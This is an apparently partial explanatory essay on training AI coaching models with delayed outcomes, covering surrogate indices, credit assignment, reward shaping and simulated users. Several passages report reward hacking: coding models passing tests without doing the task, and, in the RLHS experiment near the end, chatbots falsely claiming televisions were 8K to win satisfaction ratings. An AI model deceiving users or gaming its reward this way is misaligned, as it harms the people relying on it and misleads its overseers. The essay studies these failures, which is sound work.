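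The paradox can occur without any direct harm. In *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023), Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues describe a change that makes loyal subscribers more active and wavering ones slightly less active. The invented figures below show how this can make an index misleading.

| Users | Share who click, before and after | Return if they click | Return if they don't | Share who return, before and after |
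|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal half | 60%, then 80% | 90% | 90% | 90%, then 90% |
| Wavering half | 20%, then 10% | 50% | 20% | 26%, then 23% |
| Everyone | 40%, then 45% | 80% | 43% | 58%, then 56.5% |

Returns fall from 58% to 56.5%, even though clicking never makes anyone less likely to return. A developer who sees only the history in the bottom row would expect the extra clicks to raise returns to about 60%, but those clicks came from people who would have returned anyway. If the developer had recorded who was loyal and included that in X, the index would have given the correct figure.

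The hidden cause is often something nobody records. Bibaut and colleagues give the example of free time, which makes people both watch more on a streaming service and keep their subscriptions. An index that ignores free time therefore overestimates the value of extra viewing. They propose learning from many past experiments, in which random assignment changes how much people watch for reasons unrelated to their free time. A service can then check whether the experiments that increased viewing also increased later subscriptions, and by how much.

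### The Boston Globe's discounts

The examples so far used a surrogate to judge an action that someone had already chosen. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) used one to learn a policy, which is closer to training a model. The *Boston Globe* wanted to know which digital subscribers to offer a discount to keep them from cancelling, but the full benefit would take three years to appear.

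The first experiment, in August 2018, covered about 45,000 subscribers. An algorithm offered 806 of them eight weeks at $4.99 a week instead of $6.93, choosing at random but with a higher chance for people who seemed likely to cancel. The researchers recorded six months of surrogates: what each subscriber paid and how many articles they read in each of the website's 20 most visited sections. From older records, they built an index that predicted three-year revenue. They used the index to learn a policy that would give the discount to 21% of subscribers, and estimated a gain of $40 per subscriber over three years (confidence interval $10 to $75).

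The second experiment, in July 2019, covered about 95,000 subscribers. It used the learned policy, with some added randomness, to choose 5,688 people, who received a thank-you email, a $20 gift card or one of four discounts. The new data led to a cheaper policy that would give about a quarter of subscribers nothing, a quarter only the email, and most of the rest one of the two smallest discounts. The estimated gain was $30 per subscriber (confidence interval $12 to $50).

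Together, the two policies were worth an estimated $4–5 million over three years. This figure is a projection from the index, because three years had not yet passed. To check the method, the researchers compared a policy learned from the six-month index with one learned from actual revenue over the 18 months after the first experiment. The index-based policy earned $8 less per subscriber, with a confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more. That rules out a very large loss, but not one big enough to matter to a newspaper. The index-based and revenue-based policies made the same choice for 72% of subscribers.

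Policies that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat giving nobody a discount. A likely explanation is that an eight-week discount costs up to $16 immediately, while a subscriber who stays because of it repays that money over years. The index also failed when it used only the first month of data, before anyone had returned to full price. With six months of data, an index built from revenue alone did about as well as one that also used data on reading, although the estimates were too noisy to rule out a difference. The main improvement may therefore have come from using early revenue to predict later revenue, rather than from measuring more things.

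Yang and colleagues also prove that a surrogate index can be accurate enough to choose an action without being accurate enough to estimate the action's effect. To choose correctly, the index only has to predict whether the effect is positive or negative for each kind of person. If it predicts that a discount will earn $30 from a certain kind of subscriber and the discount really earns $10, the policy still makes the right choice.

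### What online platforms have found

Online platforms have more experience with surrogates than almost anyone, because they run thousands of short A/B tests a year but care about results months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, August 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Their standard problem was to use a one-week test to predict how a change to a ranking algorithm would affect the number of daily users after six months. The paper notes that changes to a chatbot may raise a similar problem.

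The participants largely agreed that early and late effects rarely have opposite signs. Microsoft researchers, for example, looked for a test where a significant result later became significant in the other direction and found none. The size of an effect changes more often. A notification badge at Pinterest raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and 2.5% later. At the music service Pandora, the effects of playing more advertisements could more than double between the second month and the end of the first year.

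They also found that a simple surrogate, the early value of the outcome itself, is often hard to beat. For example, a service can use viewing over two weeks to predict viewing over two months. More elaborate indices are harder to explain to decision-makers, who often need to know why the number changed.

The most detailed public evidence for simple surrogates comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared launch decisions based on a 14-day surrogate index with decisions based on 63 days of data, for 1,098 new versions of the company's recommendation algorithms. The decisions agreed about 95% of the time. Of the versions that would have launched based on the index, 79% also passed on the 63-day data, and these made up 65% of all the versions that passed. None of the versions selected using the index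 turned out to be significantly harmful.

The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds. The three percentages together imply that only about one version in ten deserved a launch, so a rule that launched nothing would have agreed about 90% of the time. The index also overlaps with the outcome, which was average daily activity over all 63 days, including the 14 that the index used. The results are still good evidence for short tests. Zhang and colleagues estimate that Netflix could make up for the missed improvements by running 53% more experiments, and two-week tests leave time for up to four times as many.

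Reversals do happen, and they often involve the quality of what people see. The first two cases in the table come from *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), and the others come from Sigerson and colleagues.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook ranked a random group's posts with fewer checks on quality, such as those against clickbait | After a month, users saw about 0.4% more posts | After two years, they were less active overall |
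| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, it was higher than in the comparison group |
| Facebook sent only the more relevant notifications | Time spent on the site fell | After a year, it was higher than in the comparison group |
| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | Users put more effort into refining their searches | They came back less often |

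The workshop participants also saw reversals in games that charge players aggressively and in some pricing experiments. They acknowledged that little systematic evidence about long-term effects is public, so they called reversals "rare" based mostly on their own experience.

### From launch decisions to training

These findings are less reassuring for a developer who wants to use a surrogate as a reward. When a company decides what to launch, it chooses among a few versions that people designed, usually to improve the product, whereas reinforcement learning repeatedly selects among thousands of outputs.

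This repeated selection makes rare failures much more important. Suppose one possible message in 1,000 raises the surrogate while harming the user. A team that tests five messages has about a 0.5% chance of including a harmful one. A training run that samples 10,000 will encounter about ten, and because they score well, training will make them more common. Coding models have learned to pass tests without doing the task. The Netflix results can't rule out failures this rare. By the percentages Zhang and colleagues report, a team using the index would have launched fewer than 100 versions. Seeing no harmful ones among that many is compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

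Training also moves the surrogate further than most product tests, which barely change it. Athey and colleagues show that when the relation between surrogate and outcome differs between the old and new data, the resulting error is small if the action barely changes the surrogate. In the headline example, a 10-point rise in clicks came with 5 points of direct harm. Suppose training pushes clicks from 30% to 90% with more of the same headlines, and the harm grows in proportion. The index would predict a rise in returns from 46% to 58%, but returns would fall to 28%. Sigerson and colleagues point out that teams usually end tests with very large effects early, so past experiments contain little evidence about changes this large.

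A trained model may also find new ways to raise the surrogate. The workshop participants generally agreed that an index works well only for the kind of experiment it came from. One described a service where activity on day 7 had predicted activity on day 60. A team could raise day-7 activity by sending a notification every seven days, but day-7 activity would then no longer reliably predict day-60 activity. A language model can change almost anything about its text, including its quality, and many of the reversals platforms have seen involved changes in quality.

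Ranking algorithms, however, have optimised predicted clicks, comments and viewing time for years without driving users away. Cunningham and colleagues report that when some users were given a mostly chronological feed in 2020, their time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the next three months. But the usual rankings also included checks on quality, and a ranking algorithm can only choose among posts that already exist. Platforms have also had to change their surrogates. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but more users stayed in the long run, although neither this result nor the feed experiment shows that users were better off.

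The *Boston Globe* policy is encouraging because it came from optimising a surrogate, but it could only choose among offers that people had written. A coach trained on the same kind of index could write its own offers, including ones that make people feel ashamed to cancel.

A surrogate can still be a good reward if the developer limits how far training can exploit it, for example with a KL penalty. The developer can also add real outcomes as they arrive. *Policy Learning for Balancing Short-Term and Long-Term Rewards* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for data in which everyone has an early result but only some have a late one. The method maximises one result while keeping the other above a chosen minimum. For example, the coach could try to create as many habits as possible without letting the estimated share of users with controlled blood pressure fall below its current level.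 The method assumes that the recorded data explain whose late results are missing. This assumption would fail if people skipped the clinic because they felt worse for reasons the app never recorded.

### Checking a surrogate before and during training

1. **Look for ways it could mislead.** *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. Could the action harm the outcome by another route? Could a common cause explain why the surrogate and the outcome go together? Could the action change the surrogate in different people from those for whom the surrogate matters? A nurse or physiotherapist may answer these better than a data scientist.
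2. **Replay old experiments.** Find experiments that ran until the late outcome arrived, hide that outcome and predict it from the early data. Compare the surrogate with the early value of the outcome and with a rule that launches nothing. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix used 123 past tests to estimate the total long-term gain from several launch rules, and then adopted a new surrogate. A developer with no long experiments has to run at least one, because Sigerson and colleagues found no substitute.
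3. **Use different people for the early and late effects.** If one group happens to contain more active users, both its early and late results will look good, even if the action did nothing. Splitting each experiment's users at random, then comparing the early effect in one half with the late effect in the other, removes this false agreement.
4. **Check different kinds of user separately.** A surrogate may work on average but fail for older users or beginners. *PROXIMA* (2026) offers a way to score an existing surrogate's reliability and find the groups where it fails.
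5. **Try to cheat.** Ask people to write messages that raise the surrogate without helping anyone, such as a request to log every trip to the kitchen as a walk. Then train a model on the surrogate for a short time, without releasing it, and have experts read its highest-scoring messages.
6. **Set a limit in advance.** Note how far past experiments moved the surrogate. If training moves it much further, pause until late outcomes from the new model are available.
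7. **Keep a comparison group.** Leave a random group of users with the old model until the late outcome arrives. This takes fewer people than testing a single message, because a year of better coaching should have a larger effect. Detecting a 12-point rise in controlled blood pressure, for example, takes about 280 people per group. If habits have increased but blood pressure has not improved, stop using the index as the reward and rebuild it with the new data.

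## Assigning credit to individual actions when the outcome comes late

Suppose the developer chooses the three-month walking habit as the reward. By then the coach has sent the desk worker 90 messages, and a single reward covers all of them. If she has formed a habit, an algorithm such as GRPO makes all 90 messages more likely, including one that suggested a walk during a thunderstorm. Otherwise, it makes them all less likely, including the one that led her to schedule a walk. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing et al., 2026) describes the same two errors in language models that act as agents.

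The errors cancel over enough users, but the developer may not have that many. Credit assignment is meant to get the same answer from fewer outcomes by working out how much each action contributed. It helps most when the coach makes many more decisions before the outcome arrives, and much less when the coach only has to wait.

### Value functions and discounting

A state is everything the policy knows at one step, such as the user's history and whether she has made a plan. The value of a state, V(s), is the total reward that the policy can expect from there on. If an action earns a reward r and leads from state s to state s′, its estimated advantage is

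advantage = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Take it as 1 for now.

In the earlier invented example, a user who makes a plan has a 56% chance of having a habit after three months, and one who doesn't has a 44% chance. If the coach picks specific and vague messages equally often, the value before the message is 0.50. When the user makes a plan, the value rises to 0.56 and the message gets a credit of 0.06 the same day. When she doesn't, the credit is −0.06. Later events don't affect this credit. With exact values, about 3 users instead of about 280 would be enough for a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.

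The developer first has to learn those values, though. By the rule for A/B tests, telling 56% from 44% takes about 280 people in each group. The developer has to collect this data only once and can then score many different messages. The value function works like a surrogate index, and unrecorded causes such as free time can bias it in the same way.

Algorithms often learn values with the Bellman update, which replaces a state's estimated value, V(s), with the average of r + γV(s′), the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Pignatelli and colleagues explain that repeating this update brings the estimates closer to the true values. But each round carries information back only one step. If the only reward comes after 500 steps, it takes about 500 rounds to change the first state's value, unless the algorithm looks several steps ahead.

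The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ. A reward 500 steps away counts for 0.7% of its full amount when γ is 0.99, and 61% when γ is 0.999. Discounting reduces noise from distant events, but it also gives more credit to actions closer to the outcome. In a year of daily messages with γ at 0.99, the first message would get 2.6% as much credit for the final blood pressure as the last one, even if the first message started the habit. Schubert (2022) objects in *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* that when every action in a sequence is necessary, they all deserve equal credit.

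### Shaping the reward

Potential-based shaping gives partial credit for steps such as opening the calendar, without changing which policy is best. The developer chooses a potential, Φ(s), which says how promising each state looks, and adds this amount to the reward at every step:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If γ is 1 and a walk in the calendar has a potential of 0.1, the coach earns 0.1 when the user adds the walk and loses 0.1 when she deletes it. Persuading her to add and delete it repeatedly therefore earns no net reward.

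With later additions discounted like any other reward, the terms cancel in pairs. After T steps, all that remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is fixed before the first action. If the developer sets the potential of every final state to zero, the other term disappears. The total reward for every sequence of actions from the same start then changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published this result in 1999.

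A good potential speeds up learning, while a bad one slows it, possibly so much that training ends before the policy recovers. If Φ equals the value function of the best policy, the shaped reward is the advantage, so the best action has the highest immediate reward. Shaping doesn't help an algorithm that adds up the rewards and applies the total to every step. GRPO compares replies that start from the same state, so with γ at 1, shaping changes all their totals equally, and subtracting the group mean removes the change.

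### Redistributing the return

The return is the total reward for a whole sequence. RUDDER, a method that Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced in 2019, moves parts of the return to earlier steps. A network reads the sequence so far and predicts the final return. Each step then gets the change in the prediction:

credit at step t = prediction after step t − prediction before step t

For the desk worker, the prediction might start at 0.50, rise to 0.56 when she makes a plan and to 0.65 when she takes a walk that week, and end at 1 when she has a habit. The credits are the increases: 0.06, 0.09 and 0.35. They add up to the outcome minus the starting prediction. No action could have changed that starting prediction, so redistribution preserves the best policy for the same reason as shaping. The network learns directly from the final return, so information doesn't have to travel back one step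 at a time.

Inaccurate predictions lead to inaccurate credits. A network trained on too few users may learn to predict a habit whenever someone mentions new shoes, and then credit whatever the coach wrote just before. Even an accurate prediction can mislead, because the user may have bought the shoes out of enthusiasm that the coach did nothing to create.

### Hindsight credit

Hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2019, starts from the outcome and asks how much more likely an action is once the outcome is known. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the ratio is

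h(a | s, success) / π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and h is the probability that it took that action in that state given that it later succeeded. By Bayes' rule, the ratio h / π(a | s) equals the chance of success after taking that action divided by the overall chance of success from that state.

The coach sends specific messages half the time. Among users who end up with a habit, 53% received a specific message, so the ratio is 0.53/0.50 = 1.06. For vague messages it is 0.94. For the thunderstorm message it is about 1, so that message gets neither credit nor blame. An algorithm that has learned h can also assign credit to messages the coach could have sent but didn't.

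Schubert tested the method on small artificial tasks. With a perfect h, it learned significantly better than standard time-based credit on all of them. With an estimated h, it had difficulty learning because h depends on the policy, and the policy changed faster than the estimate could adjust. Training h on extra data from a different policy could make learning worse. When Schubert added irrelevant variables to the tasks and supplied a correct causal graph showing which variables to ignore, the method beat standard credit on several tasks.

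If the developer estimates h from final outcomes alone, telling a share of 53% from one of 50% takes as many users as comparing the two messages directly. Hindsight saves data only if the estimate carries over between similar situations or uses events that occur before the final outcome.

### Making tasks longer step by step

A curriculum trains the model on short tasks before long ones. In *h1*, researchers built long tasks by chaining school mathematics problems, so that each answer became a number in the next question. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, rewarding only the final answer.

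| Training | Two problems | Four problems | Five problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Five-problem chains only | 43.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Random mix of lengths | 12.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Curriculum | 58.5% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

Before training, the model solved 82.8% of single problems. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have solved 68.5% of two-problem chains, almost twice as many as it did. Carrying a result from one problem to the next is therefore a separate skill, and training on single problems barely improved it. Training on the random mix left the model worse than it was before training, so comparing the curriculum with that mix may overstate the curriculum's benefit.

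The paper also explains the advantage of a curriculum with a simplified mathematical model. If each step is right with probability 0.5, given that the earlier ones were, a chain of 20 succeeds about once in a million attempts. The number of attempts needed for a useful update is then proportional to 1/0.5²⁰, and it grows exponentially with the length of the chain. A curriculum adds one step at a time and moves on when the newest step is reliable enough. To solve half of all 20-step chains, each step has to be right about 96.6% of the time, which is an error rate of 0.034. Close to that point, the number of attempts needed for an update is proportional to only 1/0.034, or about 29. In general, it grows in proportion to the length of the chain.

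This result assumes that the model has separate parameters for the skill needed at each depth, so training on short chains can't teach or damage the later skills. It also assumes that the model doesn't forget earlier steps, that each step starts with a success rate not close to 0 or 1, and that the gradient doesn't shrink too quickly as a step approaches the required accuracy. Real networks share parameters between skills and sometimes forget, so the exponential saving describes the simplified model, not any measured training run.

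A curriculum would help the coach less. A model rarely succeeds on a long mathematics chain, but about half of the coach's users have controlled blood pressure after a year whichever message they receive. The difficulty is identifying which of these successes the coach caused. A year of good health also can't be shortened to a week of walking in the way that five problems can be shortened to two, so rewarding the week first means relying on a surrogate.

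### Step-level credit for language agents

Language agents search the web, use tools and act in simulated worlds, so one attempt may contain dozens of actions. GRPO uses the same baseline for all of them, the average result from the starting point. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, point out that this baseline is a poor fit for later actions, because an agent that has just found the right web page is far more likely to succeed than it was at the start. PPO's value network can adjust for this, but it needs time to learn.

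Their method, Hindsight Policy Optimization, applies hindsight credit to text. Two search queries with the same meaning may share hardly any words, so counting how often each exact query leads to success would take far too much data. The method uses a second network to turn each situation and action into a list of numbers, with similar meanings close together. It compares the steps from all attempts with the steps from successful ones, and gives a higher score to steps that lie closer to the successful ones. The final advantage is a weighted average of this step score and GRPO's score for the whole attempt:

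advantage = (attempt score + ω × step score) / (1 + ω)

where ω sets the weight of the step score. The extra calculation took less than 1% of the training time. In the version that did best with the smaller model, the successful examples come from attempts collected before training, so the model can learn even from a group in which every attempt fails.

The step score is less noisy but biased, because similar text can have different effects. "Walk before you take your tablet" and "walk after you take your tablet" would lie close together, even if only one made the user dizzy.

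Huo and colleagues use the environment's own replies to judge each step, at more than one timescale. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the reply "Nothing happens" gives a step a credit of −1, while "You pick up…" gives +1. A second credit becomes negative when the last few actions have all failed or made no visible progress. The method adds the two with chosen weights to get C, and multiplies the step's usual return by

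1 + λC

within fixed limits, where λ sets the strength of the adjustment. The original return still supplies the long-term signal.

The table gives success rates or average accuracy as percentages. SearchQA has seven sets of questions that require web-style searches, TextCraft is a crafting game, and WebShop is a simulated shop with more than a million products. GraphGPO is another step-level method.

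| Benchmark | Model size (parameters) | GRPO | Another method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA (Jiang and colleagues) | 3 billion | 34.7 | 34.6 (PPO) | 39.2 |
| SearchQA (Jiang and colleagues) | 7 billion | 39.5 | 40.5 (PPO) | 43.9 |
| TextCraft (Jiang and colleagues) | 7 billion | 87.0 | 89.0 (PPO) | 93.0 |
| ALFWorld (Huo and colleagues) | 1.5 billion | 77.9 | 92.7 (GraphGPO) | 95.3 |
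| ALFWorld (Huo and colleagues) | 7 billion | 83.3 | 95.3 (GraphGPO) | 96.0 |
| WebShop (Huo and colleagues) | 1.5 billion | 71.4 | 78.7 (GraphGPO) | 75.9 |
| WebShop (Huo and colleagues) | 7 billion | 75.0 | 80.3 (GraphGPO) | 78.9 |

Step-level credit clearly beats GRPO on these tasks. The evidence that the newest method beats other step-level methods is weaker. GraphGPO completed more WebShop purchases successfully, but Huo and colleagues' method chose products that matched the instructions more closely on average. They also took many of the comparison figures from other papers instead of rerunning the methods.

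Giving the intermediate signals too much weight lowered the score. On ALFWorld, doubling the weight of the recent-history credit from its best setting cut the score from 95.3 to 89.9, below the 92.0 that the smaller model reached with no adjustment. Multiplying the return can reduce the credit for a useless step in a successful attempt, but if a failed attempt earns 0, a useful step in it still earns 0.

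A coach has no reply as clear as "Nothing happens". A user who writes "thanks, great idea" may or may not take the walk.

### Charging for messages that tire the user

A reminder may help today but make the user less likely to read tomorrow's. Oralytics, an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush well, accounts for this by subtracting a penalty from the reward. Twice a day, an hour before the person usually brushes, an algorithm decides whether to send a reminder, and an electric toothbrush measures the brushing that follows.

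The researchers expected too little data for a full value function, so they used a contextual bandit, a simple algorithm that predicts only the immediate reward of each choice. It would normally ignore any effect on later days. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, defined the reward as

R = Q − C

where Q is brushing quality and C is the cost of a prompt. Quality is the number of seconds spent brushing minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. The cost applies only when the algorithm sends a prompt, and has two parts:

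- ξ₁ if the person has recently brushed well (an average quality above 111 seconds) and received prompts more than about half the time
- ξ₂ if the person has recently received prompts more than about 80% of the time, however well they brush

The Bellman equation explains why this can work. Sending a prompt is the better choice only if the immediate gain exceeds the loss in future value. The bandit can't estimate that loss, so C serves as a rough estimate. If a prompt increases brushing by 10 seconds tonight but reduces it by 15 seconds over the following week, setting C to 15 correctly leads the bandit not to send it.

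The team chose ξ₁ and ξ₂ by simulation. They built simulated users from 13 people's brushing records, assumed how strongly each would respond to prompts, and made them less responsive after too many. In every version of the simulation, brushing was worst with no penalty, and the team planned to set both ξ₁ and ξ₂ to 100. But the simulated users tired under exactly the conditions that triggered the penalty, so the simulation shows that the penalty helps only if real people tire the way the team assumed. Unlike shaping, a wrong penalty can change which policy is best. At these settings, the penalty for a frequently prompted person who brushes well is 200, more than the reward for a perfect session.

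*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a trial of the system with real patients. The trial enrolled 79 people for 70 days each, with 140 decisions per person, but because of an engineering fault, only 72 people's data were usable. The algorithm pooled everyone's data and updated its estimates every Sunday.

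To check whether the algorithm had really learned anything, the researchers reran it 500 times on simulated patients for whom prompts made no difference in a given situation, then compared these runs with the real one. The algorithm had learned that prompts helped in the evening when someone had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app the day before. It had also learned that they didn't help in the morning when someone was already brushing almost ideally, had received several prompts and had opened the app. For poor brushers in the morning, its estimate of the benefit rose steadily during the trial, but the simulated runs often showed the same rise by chance, so the rise was weak evidence of learning.

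These results don't show whether the patients' teeth or brushing improved. According to the trial's registration, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, everyone was in a single group. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* lists a follow-up trial with 230 people as running from January 2026 to September 2027. That trial has a comparison group that uses the toothbrush without the coaching, so it can measure the benefit of the whole programme but not of the learning algorithm alone.

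### Twelve decisions and one weekly outcome

*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) addresses a harder problem. Its trial, ADAPT, is scheduled to begin in autumn 2026 and will follow 150 heart patients for about 36 weeks. For half of them, an algorithm will decide twice a day, from Monday to Saturday, whether to suggest some activity. The outcome is a weekly questionnaire about how the person feels about being active, so there is only one score for every 12 decisions.

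The researchers use a causal diagram drawn by experts to divide the score. In the diagram, a suggestion can help by changing how the person expects to feel about activity and how many steps they take in the next four hours. Both affect that week's score. A suggestion can also be a burden, and the person may then open the app less, stop wearing the activity tracker or skip the daily survey. These reactions make the app seem less useful the following week, which affects feelings about activity a week later.

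The algorithm uses the diagram in two ways. It treats the estimated usefulness of the app, e, as a potential, which makes the reward for week w

(estimated feelings in week w + 1) + γe(w + 1) − e(w)

It also learns to divide the weekly reward among the 12 decisions based on the situation at each one and the mediators recorded after it. If four suggestions went out and only the one on Tuesday morning led to a walk, the decision to send that one can get most of the credit.

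The researchers compared designs in a simulator fitted to 28 people from an earlier trial, using 200 simulated trials of 75 people each. Standard reinforcement learning did no better than sending suggestions at random. Neither did shaping alone, which still gave each week's 12 decisions a single shared number. Only the design that combined shaping with redistribution beat random sending. The gain was small when suggestions had a weak or medium effect, and clear only when the researchers made the path through step counts stronger. A weekly discount of 0.9 did better than 0.5, which gave almost no weight to results more than two weeks away.

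The simulator used the same causal diagram as the algorithm, so its results show how much the method gains only when the diagram is right. Even then, the gains were mostly small.

### When the middle of the chain is missing or wrong

If nobody records anything between the messages and the outcome, most of these methods lack the data they need. The value function has no new information to change its estimate from one message to the next, and a potential has no intermediate measurements to depend on. A return predictor can use only the messages, so it has to learn their effects from the same noisy outcomes. The developer can still compare outcomes across many users, or make fewer decisions by keeping one style of message for each user. Recording a mediator, even with a one-question survey, may help more than using a better algorithm.

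A wrong diagram is harder to notice. Suppose a pushy message makes a user more likely to walk that day, which raises her chance of forming a habit by 3 percentage points. The message also makes her dread the app, which lowers the chance by 5 points. If the diagram includes the effect through walking but has no arrow for dread, redistribution credits the message with +3 points instead of its true effect of −2, and leaves the −5 unexplained.

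If the developer leaves the unexplained part at the end of the sequence and gives each message credit for everything that follows it, the pushy message's credit averages −2, which is correct, but it again includes the noise from everything else in the user's life. If the developer gives each message only its own share, the noise falls, but the coach learns to be pushy.

Researchers can detect such an error when the actions vary randomly. ADAPT keeps the probability of a suggestion between 10% and 90% whenever the participant has suggestions switched on, so its researchers will have comparable moments with and without one. They can check whether suggestions still predict the weekly score after accounting for the recorded mediators. If so, the diagram may be missing a path, and the developer should find and measure it before relying on the divided credit.

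## Simulating people and consequences during training

Recording what happens between a message and its outcome helps to divide the credit, but it doesn't produce more outcomes. The desk worker reads one message on Sunday evening and lives through one week. The developer can't replay that week with a different message, or run a thousand copies of it at once. An untrained model also shouldn't practise on her, since a bad suggestion could injure her knee. A simulator is a program that imitates users or the consequences of what they do. Using one avoids these problems, but it means training the model on an imitation.

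### Why repeated attempts matter

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that reinforcement learning needs tasks that are "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that a model can attempt them many times in parallel from the same starting point. Using ordinary websites and programs is less grindable than coding, and he offers this as one reason models had improved at it more slowly, even though it is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item. A developer can give a thousand coding agents identical copies of a software project, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents trying the same checkout. Developers can build copies of popular websites, but this takes a lot of work.

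Patel acknowledges other explanations, such as a shortage of good training data with images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repeatability. His argument is more convincing for businesses, court cases and elections, where each attempt takes months or years and nobody can rerun it with one decision changed.

Rerunning events with one decision changed would save a lot of data. In the earlier example, a specific message changed the final blood pressure result for one user in 83, and reaching a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 took about 6,900 real outcomes. A perfect simulator could run each user's year twice, with the same illnesses, job changes and weather but a different message. If the specific message never made anyone worse off, about 82 such pairs would be enough. However, the simulator would have to correctly predict the message's effect on that one user in 83.

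Patel also suggests that models could build simulations of the situations they meet at work and practise in them. EfficientZero, a game-playing model, learned Atari games from about two hours of real play by playing dozens of imagined games for each real step. Patel calls applying this to work speculative, because the world is much harder to simulate than a game.

### Hindsight simulation

People who rate an assistant at the end of a conversation have to guess how its advice will turn out, and their guess depends on what the assistant has just told them. A shopper who hears that a television has 8K resolution may give a high rating even if the claim is false. In *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose simulating the purchase and showing the evaluator its result before asking for a rating.

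Let z be the shopper's state of mind after the conversation, s the true state of the world, and EU(s, z) the expected utility of what she goes on to do. There are then two ways to value the conversation:

- foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the shopper's own beliefs
- hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from a world model

The assistant can increase the foresight value by raising the shopper's hopes, because its words affect both what she does and how well she expects it to turn out. Its words affect the hindsight value only through what she does. The world model, which predicts facts or events in the world, samples the facts about the television without seeing the conversation, so a false claim doesn't make the simulated television better.

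The researchers scored a shopper's utility as −1 if she bought a product that failed her requirement and 0 if she bought nothing. Otherwise, her utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid. If she paid $1,800 when a $1,500 television would have met her requirement, her utility was 0.83.

Suppose a listing doesn't state a television's resolution, the world model gives the television a 30% chance of being 8K, and no cheaper option could qualify. If the assistant claims the television is 8K and the shopper believes this, the foresight value is 1. The hindsight value of buying is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4. If the assistant admits not knowing and she buys nothing, both values are 0. Immediate ratings therefore favour the unsupported claim, while hindsight ratings favour the honest answer.

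The honest answer would still get the highest reward if the world model wrongly put the chance at 40%. If it put the chance at 60%, buying would have a hindsight value of 0.2, and a false claim might be the best way to get her to buy. Drawing the facts independently removes the reward for false hope itself, but the assistant can still be rewarded for talking someone into a bad decision if the world model is wrong.

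The simulation also has to run long enough to compare policies accurately. Liang and colleagues prove that if it stops after N steps, the error in comparing two policies is at most γ^(N+1) times the largest possible difference, where γ is the discount factor. With daily steps and γ at 0.99, the bound is 73% of that difference after 30 days and 2.5% after a year.

#### The shopping experiment

In the main experiment, a chatbot saw the prices and eight features of three products, such as televisions or laptops. Some features were listed as unspecified. The simulated customer couldn't see the features and had to ask about them. The language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, chose a product or none, simulated the outcome and judged which of two conversations was better. The researchers trained small Llama chatbots on 10,000 such comparisons.

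When the judge saw only the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. One chatbot told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The table shows the final results for Llama-2-7B trained with PPO.

| Basis for the judge's comparisons | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Utility (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation alone | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| The conversation and an outcome simulated by the 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
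| The conversation and an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

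| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first rating would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots. This is good evidence for hindsight feedback when the outcome is a fact someone can look up. The effect of a year of walking on a particular user is much harder to simulate, and the researchers acknowledge that long, multi-stage consequences may need more adaptive simulation.

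### Scoring a reply by where the conversation goes

Hindsight simulation simulates what happens after a conversation. A user simulator, a model that writes the user's messages, can be used to generate the rest of the conversation. This matters for clarifying questions, which solve nothing immediately but may lead to a better answer later.

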